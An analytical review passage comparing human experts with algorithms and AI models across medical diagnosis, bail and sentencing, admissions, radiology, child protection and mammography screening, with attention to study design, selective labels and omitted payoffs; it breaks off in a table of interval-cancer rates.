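All the comparisons so far had a short list of possible answers. Diagnosing a patient without such a list is much more open-ended, so it falls outside Meehl's claim for rules. Two 2026 studies in *Science* tested language models on this task.

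Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and others watch costs and check for errors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a test of the system on 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or program begins with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model answers from the full case file, and makes up a plausible test result if the file has none. A third model marks the final diagnosis against the published one.

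In that version, 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists were right in 20% of the cases they tried, and the most accurate form of MAI-DxO was right in 85.5%. The doctors could not look anything up, because a search might have led them to the published answer. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this took away the textbooks and colleagues that doctors rely on, and that 21 doctors were too few for broad conclusions.

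The version in *Science* addresses part of the objection. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that generalists with reference materials got 36% of the journal cases right and those without got 22%, while MAI-DxO got 83%. On 325 emergency department cases, chosen to be more typical, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The doctors still worked alone, and they were generalists. In practice, specialists or whole teams would handle most of the journal cases, and the study did not test them, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The 36% is a fair estimate of how often one generalist with some books can diagnose a very hard case, but not of how often a hospital can.

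Most of the lead came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt got 79% of the journal cases right, so Microsoft's panel added only about four points. The panel did cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. With the newer GPT-5.5, it raised accuracy from 72% to almost 87%, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

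The emergency cases are a selected group. All the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the selection required an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis and excluded patients who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the official diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on many of them, and scores near 85% may be close to the highest possible. None of the journal patients was healthy either, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

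The other study in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), came from a team at Harvard and neighbouring hospitals. The team ran most of its experiments on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model. On 143 of the journal's cases, with the facts laid out in advance, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 78% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The answers to such cases are published, so the model may have been trained on them. Accuracy was 80% on cases from before the end of the model's training data and 74% on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

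Their most informative experiment used o1 itself and real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, describes the method. The researchers drew 80 cases at random from two weeks of emergency patients whom the hospital had admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The model and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text from each record, as it stood at three moments, and each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had read the whole record including follow-up visits, graded the lists without being told who had written them, and almost always said they couldn't tell. The published version covers 76 patients. The table shows for how many of them the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to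 it.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission it was two patients ahead of the first doctor, which is no real difference. The comparison included only two doctors, and they differed from each other by seven patients at admission, so another pair might have changed the result.

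Because this sample was selected at random, it resembles ordinary hospital work much more closely than a set of teaching cases does. But it came from one hospital, and Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. The mathematician Wei Xing notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the errors could be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, which the average would not show.

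The study's other results were mixed. On five written cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources in an earlier study. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97%, against 74% for doctors, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed, which may be the most important of these tasks in an emergency department.

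I would not put much weight on any single percentage here.

Doctors' and models' scores both shifted by ten points or more depending on the cases, reference materials and prompt. The model's lead is harder to dismiss, because two teams found it using different cases and marking methods. Meehl's exemption for open-ended questions now looks doubtful for diagnosis from written records.

Researchers have begun testing diagnostic systems with real patients. According to Inc. Russia, Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 in which AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched live. Microsoft plans to run MAI-DxO alongside normal care at the same hospital and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

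### What the design leaves out

Giving both sides the same file is the cleanest way to find out which combines information better. If the rule wins, it can't be because it had more facts. The Boston emergency test was set up this way, but in Microsoft's test each participant chose what to ask and so ended up with different facts. Microsoft's result is not explained by money spent on tests, however, because in the 2025 version one setting of MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and spent about $2,400 a case, while the doctors spent almost $3,000. The system seems to have both asked better questions and drawn better conclusions from the answers.

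Giving the expert and the model the same file also excludes whatever the expert would have learned outside it. The two doctors in Boston never saw the patients, so nobody compared the model with the doctor at the bedside. The model read notes written by the nurse and the treating doctors, who did see the patients. By the time of admission, those notes included another doctor's assessment and plan, so the model was working partly from that doctor's diagnosis. Its reliance on these notes fits Dawes's view that people are needed to notice and record the facts even where a formula should combine them.

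Making a forecast or a diagnosis is only part of an expert's job. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors are often deciding who needs attention first, where to send a patient and what to do at once, and that the exact diagnosis can wait. Two doctors who disagree about which infection a patient has may prescribe the same antibiotic. A study that scores only the diagnosis will count errors that make no difference to the patient, and will count a correct diagnosis as a success even if it came too late to help.

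The answers in these studies have no consequences for anyone, and it is hard to know whether this favours the experts or the algorithms. The doctors in Microsoft's first test spent about 12 minutes on each case and might have tried harder with a real patient. But they also had none of the waiting rooms, night shifts and interruptions that ought to make real decisions less consistent.

Selective labels also affect the emergency and parole studies. The emergency cases came only from patients a hospital had admitted, and Burgess could check his score only against men the parole board had released.

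## Court records that compare judges with algorithms

Bail courts have produced far more evidence about judges and algorithms than any experiment. Between November 2008 and November 2013, New York City recorded 1,460,462 arrests, and 758,027 of them led to a judge's decision about release before trial. The judges made real decisions with the defendant in front of them. But these records can make an algorithm look better than it is, either because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released, or because the judges may have cared about more than the recorded outcomes.

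### Missing outcomes and missing goals

Court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, a gap known as the problem of selective labels. Suppose 100 defendants have identical recorded facts, so an algorithm must give them all the same score. The judge notices that 50 have relatives in court who promise to bring them back, while the other 50 are alone. If all 100 went free, 5 of the first group and 25 of the second would miss court. The judge releases the first group and jails the second.

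An analyst then trains an algorithm on the 50 released defendants, 5 of whom missed court. It estimates a 10% risk for everyone with these facts and recommends releasing them all. By that estimate, freeing the 50 people the judge jailed would lead to 5 missed court dates, but it would actually lead to 25. The algorithm looks better than it is because it was trained only on people the judge had already picked out as safe.

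Economists call the goals that such a comparison leaves out omitted payoffs. Suppose a jail has room for 50 of 100 defendants. Half are 19 years old, and 40% of them would miss court if released. The other half are 40 years old, and 20% of them would. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates jails the 19-year-olds, and 10 of the people it releases fail to appear. The judge jails the 40-year-olds, and 20 of the people released fail to appear. Measured only by missed court dates, the algorithm halves the failures while jailing the same number of people.

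But the judge may think that jail harms a teenager much more than a 40-year-old. If jailing a teenager is half as bad as a missed court date, and jailing a 40-year-old is a tenth as bad, the judge's choice does as much harm as 25 missed dates (20 from missed dates and 5 from jailing). The algorithm's choice does as much harm as 35 (10 from missed dates and 25 from jailing). A researcher who counted only missed dates would wrongly blame bad forecasting for the judge's higher number, when the judge was being lenient to teenagers.

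### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to deal with both problems is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They used the New York records, which are useful because state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Judges released about three quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear.

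Kleinberg and colleagues predicted this risk with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions about their charge and record, then gives everyone in the same final group the same forecast. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their forecasts. The model used the defendant's age but not their race. The researchers trained it on one set of released defendants and tested it on others.

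Of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were rearrested before their case ended. Selective labels can't explain these high rates, because the rates come from the recorded outcomes of defendants who were released. They were this high even though the judges may have seen something reassuring in the people they released.

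To compare judges with the model more generally, the team used the large differences in leniency between judges. Defendants in New York go before whichever judge is on shift, so judges who work the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants on average. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. The defendants a lenient judge releases therefore include many whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are on record.

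Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 15 miss court, while strict judges release 80 and 12 miss court. The comparison starts with the 90 people the lenient judges released and treats the ten with the highest predicted risk as if they had been jailed. If six of those ten had missed court, the remaining 80 people would account for 9 missed dates, compared with 12 for the strict judges. The outcomes are all known because a judge released everyone in the calculation. In New York, the stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in missed dates by jailing about half as many extra people. The extra people they did jail came from across the whole range of risk.

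This method can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, so it can't test a recommendation to release someone whom even the lenient judges jailed. The study's headline figures depend on such recommendations. In a simulation for the whole city, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts, an assumption that failed in the example of the relatives in court. The comparison between lenient and strict judges makes a large gain believable, but it doesn't establish those percentages.

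Kleinberg and colleagues also tested for omitted payoffs by checking whether a rule that reduced missed court dates would release more violent people or jail more Black defendants. In the simulations, violent crime fell too, and the rule could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time. These checks cover only goals for which a court keeps data, so they could not detect a judge's concern for a defendant's children or job.

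Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, attributes much of the algorithm's advantage to judges giving too much weight to the current charge. Judges can underestimate the risk of releasing someone who has a long record of missed court dates but faces a minor charge, and overestimate it for someone with a clean record who faces a serious one. Sunstein calls this "Current Offense Bias" and compares it to availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

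Few courts use a model like the one in this study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts that use a tool use a points score, and findings are mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. The New York gains were also calculated as if judges would follow every recommendation.

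### Allowing for what judges want

The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a test that allows for many possible goals a judge might have, instead of checking them one at a time. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied it to the same city's records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*.

For this test, the researchers assume that a judge tolerates a certain risk of missing court within a group, such as defendants aged 25 or under, and releases anyone whose risk is lower. The researchers don't need to know the tolerance, and the judge may use any private information to estimate the risk. If the estimates are accurate, then in every part of the group, the people released should miss court at a rate no higher than the tolerance, and the people jailed should be those who would have missed it at a rate no lower. A judge who releases one set of people with a 40%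 rate of missed dates, and jails another set from the same group whose rate would have been at most 28%, must be making mistakes, because no single tolerance justifies both decisions.

Lenient judges' records again help to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose the most lenient judges release 96 out of 100 fairly low-risk defendants, and 11 of them miss court. The other four were jailed, and any of them might have missed court too, so releasing all 100 would have led to between 11 and 15 missing court. A stricter judge with 100 similar defendants releases 75, of whom 8 miss court. Between 3 and 7 of the 25 people this judge jailed would therefore have missed court, or 12% to 28%. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require assuming that jailed and released people are alike.

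Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 cases in total. They used a model trained on other judges' cases to divide defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, then looked for contradictions between the levels. They repeated the test under several assumptions about which facts about the defendant could change a judge's tolerance: none, race alone, race and age, or race and a felony charge.

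At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. They treated defendants with high and low predicted risk too similarly. The other judges did not necessarily predict well, because the test only identifies mistakes when no tolerance for risk could explain a judge's decisions.

The test still has to exclude some goals, because if a judge's tolerance could change with every fact about a defendant, it could justify any decision. The results would mislead if something not in the records made defendants more likely to miss court and also made jailing them more harmful. This might be true of a single parent with nobody to look after the children. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore present their result as evidence of mistakes only under their assumptions about what judges want.

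For the judges who failed the test, a statistical rule did at least as well as the judge across a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date. This claim is more modest than Kleinberg's but requires fewer assumptions. New York reformed its bail law in 2019, so the share of judges who would fail may be different today.

### The value of overrides

The New York research compared a new model with judges who weren't using it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who already received an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, so leniency for other reasons is a weaker defence of their overrides.

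A judge may override an algorithm simply because they want to release more people than it recommends. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 70% of defendants with a rule that releases the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Because the judge and the rule release the same number of people, for every extra person the judge releases, the judge detains someone the rule would have released. These overrides improve accuracy if the extra people released are safer than the people detained in their place.

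The rule would release some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They extrapolated from the trend across stricter and more lenient judges, to whom the city assigns cases more or less at random. If judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%, extending the trend gives an estimate of 14% for a judge who released them all. This extrapolation is the method's weakest step, though other ways of estimating gave similar results.

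On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These better judges were no more experienced than the others, had similar politics, and were neither especially strict nor especially lenient. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded facts, so the difference seems to be in how they used private information.

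Angelova and colleagues built a second model to imitate the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges outperformed it. Whatever the better judges noticed in the courtroom therefore improved their decisions.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk people with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. These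 explanations are only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned judges to focus on particular factors.

On these figures, a court that banned overrides would reduce misconduct on average but lose the benefit of its best judges. It could instead restrict only the judges whose overrides do harm. Meehl's proposed record of experts' exceptions would help identify those judges, if the court also had data on enough judges to estimate the missing outcomes as Angelova and colleagues did.

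### Whether judges already follow rules

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples of the private information that some judges may use well. The study covers 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In these cases, 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, and a secured bond, which does.

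For each magistrate, the researchers assembled all the small decision trees that reproduced the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best tree. In about 18% of cases, none of these trees matched the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the files for 100 such cases. Some contained form errors, such as ticks against two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details at the hearing that the database lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A points score would count the missed date against him, but the magistrate granted him a personal bond. Like Meehl's broken leg, this exception is easy to check but hard to build into a formula.

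Manchanda and colleagues then removed all the cases that the trees got wrong and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of those decisions. The researchers conclude that judges generally behave like algorithms, but removing the cases was bound to make the trees look more accurate. Before the removal, the best trees reached about 85% for only four magistrates. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the original cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched most of their decisions.

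Decisions on two similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate handled both, but only about 55% of the time when two different magistrates did. Cases that look alike in the database may differ in ways that matter, but this is true of both comparisons and so doesn't easily explain the gap. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite answers 94% of the time.

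A magistrate can be fairly consistent and still treat defendants very differently from how a colleague would. In Goldberg's study, the main problem was that each psychologist applied their own policy unevenly, whereas much of the inconsistency in Houston seems to come from magistrates having different policies. Manchanda and colleagues had no data on what defendants did after release, so they can't tell whose policy predicts better. They also can't tell whether two magistrates who disagree about young defendants are making different forecasts or whether one of them thinks the young deserve more leniency.

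### What happened when courts introduced scores

A simulation in which judges always follow an algorithm shows how much a court could gain from it, but judges often don't follow it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and the results of the Dane County trial are consistent with that conclusion.

Kentucky offers an unusual chance to separate the effect of giving judges a prediction from the effect of giving them a recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research there by the economist Alex Albright. Judges in the state already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk, based on a 24-point score. In the spring of 2011, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them. In June the legislature passed a law that recommended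 no money bail for anyone rated low or moderate and made no recommendation for people rated high.

The law did not change the predictions. Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range. The two groups were almost equally risky, and judges saw only the rating, so they couldn't tell how close a defendant was to the cut-off. After the law, lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the cut-off and did not change for those just above it.

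Albright's explanation is that once the legislature had recommended release, judges could share the blame for a bad outcome. People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Judges may also have read the law as an instruction to be more lenient, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, judges had the same risk ratings before the law, so a lack of information about risk can't explain why they were stricter then. Avoiding blame is also an omitted payoff, although a court has little reason to protect that interest.

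In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges at first gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that these changes in sentencing reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

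Part of the reason was the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the score. But judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame, and they remained so even when the score was high. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have counted this kind of leniency as a failure to predict, which would exaggerate how badly judges forecast.

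The warning applies more strongly to sentencing, where judges are supposed to consider blame, than to bail in New York, where the law required them to consider only the risk of missing court. Rambachan and Ludwig also allowed for judges being more lenient towards defendants aged 25 or under, and still found judges whose decisions no such preference could explain.

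## Randomised trials of algorithmic advice to professionals

Court records show what a judge decided, but not what the same judge would have decided if an algorithm's score had been added or withheld. A randomised trial can measure the effect of this advice by randomly choosing which cases come with it. The cases with and without advice are then alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the advice.

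### What randomising the advice identifies

Randomisation also solves part of the selective-labels problem. In the Dane County bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to count false negatives (signature bonds for people who then committed a new crime) and false positives (cash bail for people who would not have committed one), but court records show only the false negatives.

Suppose there are 1,000 hearings without the score and 1,000 with it.

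| | Signature bond, new crime | Signature bond, no new crime | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 150 | 600 | 250 |
| With the score | 130 | 570 | 300 |

The judge makes 20 fewer false negatives with the score. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If 30 fewer of these people got a signature bond with the score, 30 more must have got cash bail, so false positives rise by 30. This comparison gives the change in false positives, though not the total, without guessing how the people on cash bail would have behaved.

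If needless cash bail (a false positive) is w times as bad as a new crime (a false negative), the score changes the total harm by −20 + 30w. Harm rises by 10 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and falls by 5 if needless cash bail is half as bad.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that a score shown at one hearing doesn't influence the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. That assumption would still fail if the judge learned from the scores and began to apply the same criteria in every case, which would make the advice look less influential than it was.

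The trial had no hearings decided by the score alone, so it can only put bounds on how many mistakes following the score would have led to. Suppose that, in the 1,000 hearings without the score, it would have recommended cash bail for 200 people who got signature bonds. If 60 of them committed a new crime and 140 did not, following the score would have corrected 60 mistakes and added 140. Suppose it would also have recommended signature bonds for 50 people who got cash bail. Following it would have corrected another 50 mistakes if none of these people would have offended, and added another 50 if all of them would have. In total, following the score would have produced between 30 and 130 more mistakes than the judge made.

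In this example the judge makes fewer mistakes than the score, even on the assumption most favourable to the score. With 100 such people instead of 50, the score could make anywhere from 20 fewer mistakes than the judge to 180 more, so it would be unclear from the trial which was better. The bounds are most useful when the judge seldom imposes cash bail against the score's recommendation.

### The Dane County results

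Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation from the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment. Their interim results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision differed from it in just over 30% of cases. Showing it to the judge raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions, false positives or false negatives.

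Following the score alone would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have committed no new crime, without clearly reducing the number who committed one on a signature bond. Whether this makes the score worse than the judge depends on how bad each mistake is. Across the ratios the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, the data favour the judge when needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. At lower ratios, including when the two mistakes count equally, the comparison is inconclusive.

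The researchers also looked for the best way to use the score selectively. They found that showing it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales worked best, but this would have reduced the rate of wrong decisions by just one percentage point.

The researchers then gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model Meta released in April 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, with many more false positives and no clear reduction in false negatives. It is far behind the models of 2026 and had only a few facts about each defendant, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

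### Why New York looked different

Kleinberg's simulation suggested that an algorithm could greatly reduce either missed court dates or jailing in New York, while the score in Dane County seemed to provide no benefit. These two results conflict less than they appear to.

The New York model used decision trees trained on the city's cases, whereas the Dane County score adds up points for nine facts. The New York simulation kept the number of people jailed the same as under the judges, so it tested only how well the model ranked defendants. In Dane County, the researchers used the score's existing cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. A rule can rank people better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its cut-off is too strict.

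The New York and Dane County studies also examined different decisions. New York's judges were trying to prevent missed court dates, and the simulation compared release with jail. The main Dane County results concern new crimes and compare two kinds of bond, and cash bail doesn't always mean jail because some people pay it. Dane County's results also come from a single judge, who may be as good as the one in ten judges whose overrides beat the algorithm in Angelova's study.

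Part of the New York gain may not be real, because the headline figures depend on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The Dane County bounds don't need that assumption. The New York figures also depend on judges following every recommendation, which the Dane County judge did not do.

### Which score the admissions officer sees

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) ran a field experiment at a selective American university to measure how much an algorithm's score influences admissions officers who are free to ignore it. They built two models with the same inputs and similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past data, because showing officers a deliberately worse score would have been unfair to applicants. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545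 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

Showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. This is good for applicants, who would otherwise have won or lost a place because of an arbitrary choice between models. But officers saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment can't show whether having one changed their decisions. Nor can it show whether the scores improved admissions, because there is no agreed standard for which applicants should be admitted.

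The models used past admissions to predict whom the university would admit. An admissions officer who has read the essays and references has little reason to defer to a forecast of the university's own decision. A judge might pay more attention to a forecast of something the judge can't see, such as a future crime.

### Radiologists and AI reading the same X-ray

Advice can change professionals' answers without making them more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under several experimental conditions, which varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.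 Many of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, used only the image. It had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions optimally with the radiologists' would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved towards them, closing about 18% of the gap on average, but became no more accurate overall. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

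Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, seeing its prediction made the radiologists more accurate. When it gave a probability in the middle of the range, seeing the prediction made them less accurate. People who use extra information correctly do no worse on average for having it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own incorrectly.

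Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect (the opposite of automation bias). Radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it was looking at the same image. The researchers describe a radiologist's final estimate with the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

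The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the information the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists made no allowance for the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading.

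Suppose 10% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1:4. The AI's estimate is 40%. For someone who had not seen the image, that estimate would raise the odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. But if it is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gives it full weight goes up to 60%. With b at 0.26 and, for simplicity, d at 1, the radiologist goes up to about 28%, which is a smaller mistake but still worse than ignoring the AI.

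The double counting explains why the radiologists sometimes got worse, since giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, only make its benefits smaller. It also fits the finding that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

These results support assigning each scan either to the AI or to a radiologist. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best assignment for one abnormality, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost every scan. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half, most of them without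 the AI.

The researchers calculated this assignment from the experiment's results and did not test it in a clinic. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the scans for which the AI's predictions were uncertain. They might also learn to combine those predictions with their own judgement better if they had practice and feedback, which the experiment did not give them. A more accurate AI than CheXpert would change the share of scans that should go to radiologists.

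### Doctors using a language model

Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a chatbot in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference materials, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Skilled prompting may explain part of that lead, since the researchers wrote the prompt for that test and did not train the doctors to write their own.

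A second trial by Goh's team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about how to manage a patient, and this time GPT-4 did help. The 92 doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher with it than without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors using it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thinking time may explain some of the improvement.

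Both trials used written cases and a model that newer ones outperform. Current models would give better advice, but the first trial suggests that doctors don't automatically benefit from it.

### A score for child protection teams

A child protection agency in Colorado receives more reports of abuse and neglect than it can investigate. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports and choose about 30% to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The score draws mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation. The teams could already look up nearly all the information behind it.

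The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. It randomly assigned households to have their scores either visible to the team or hidden, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Children whose teams had the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving an injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 of a standard deviation lower (p = 0.046). All six measures were lower, but none was significant at the 5% level by itself. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index. They found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care. I think the result is promising and that another county should try to repeat it.

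Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no score, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate went on to have slightly less harm. The teams did not improve by following the score, since they investigated no more children overall and no more of those with high scores.

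Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. Teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events more often in their notes. The benefit came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The researchers can't rule out that the score worked mainly as a reminder to think about the family's history.

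The score may also have reduced a racial disparity in investigations. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. This difference almost disappeared when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so a larger sample could easily give a different result.

State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, so the trial could not let the score decide alone. Like Ben-Michael and colleagues, Grimon and Mills put bounds on how well the algorithm would have done by itself. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have been worse off if the score had cancelled an investigation the team had ordered. Under realistic assumptions about how much investigations help, the teams with the score still did slightly better than this best case for the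 algorithm, but the difference was within the margin of error. The data therefore don't establish the researchers' claim that teams with the score would outperform the score alone.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

The largest of these trials, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every one. In one group of the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

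The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

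| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
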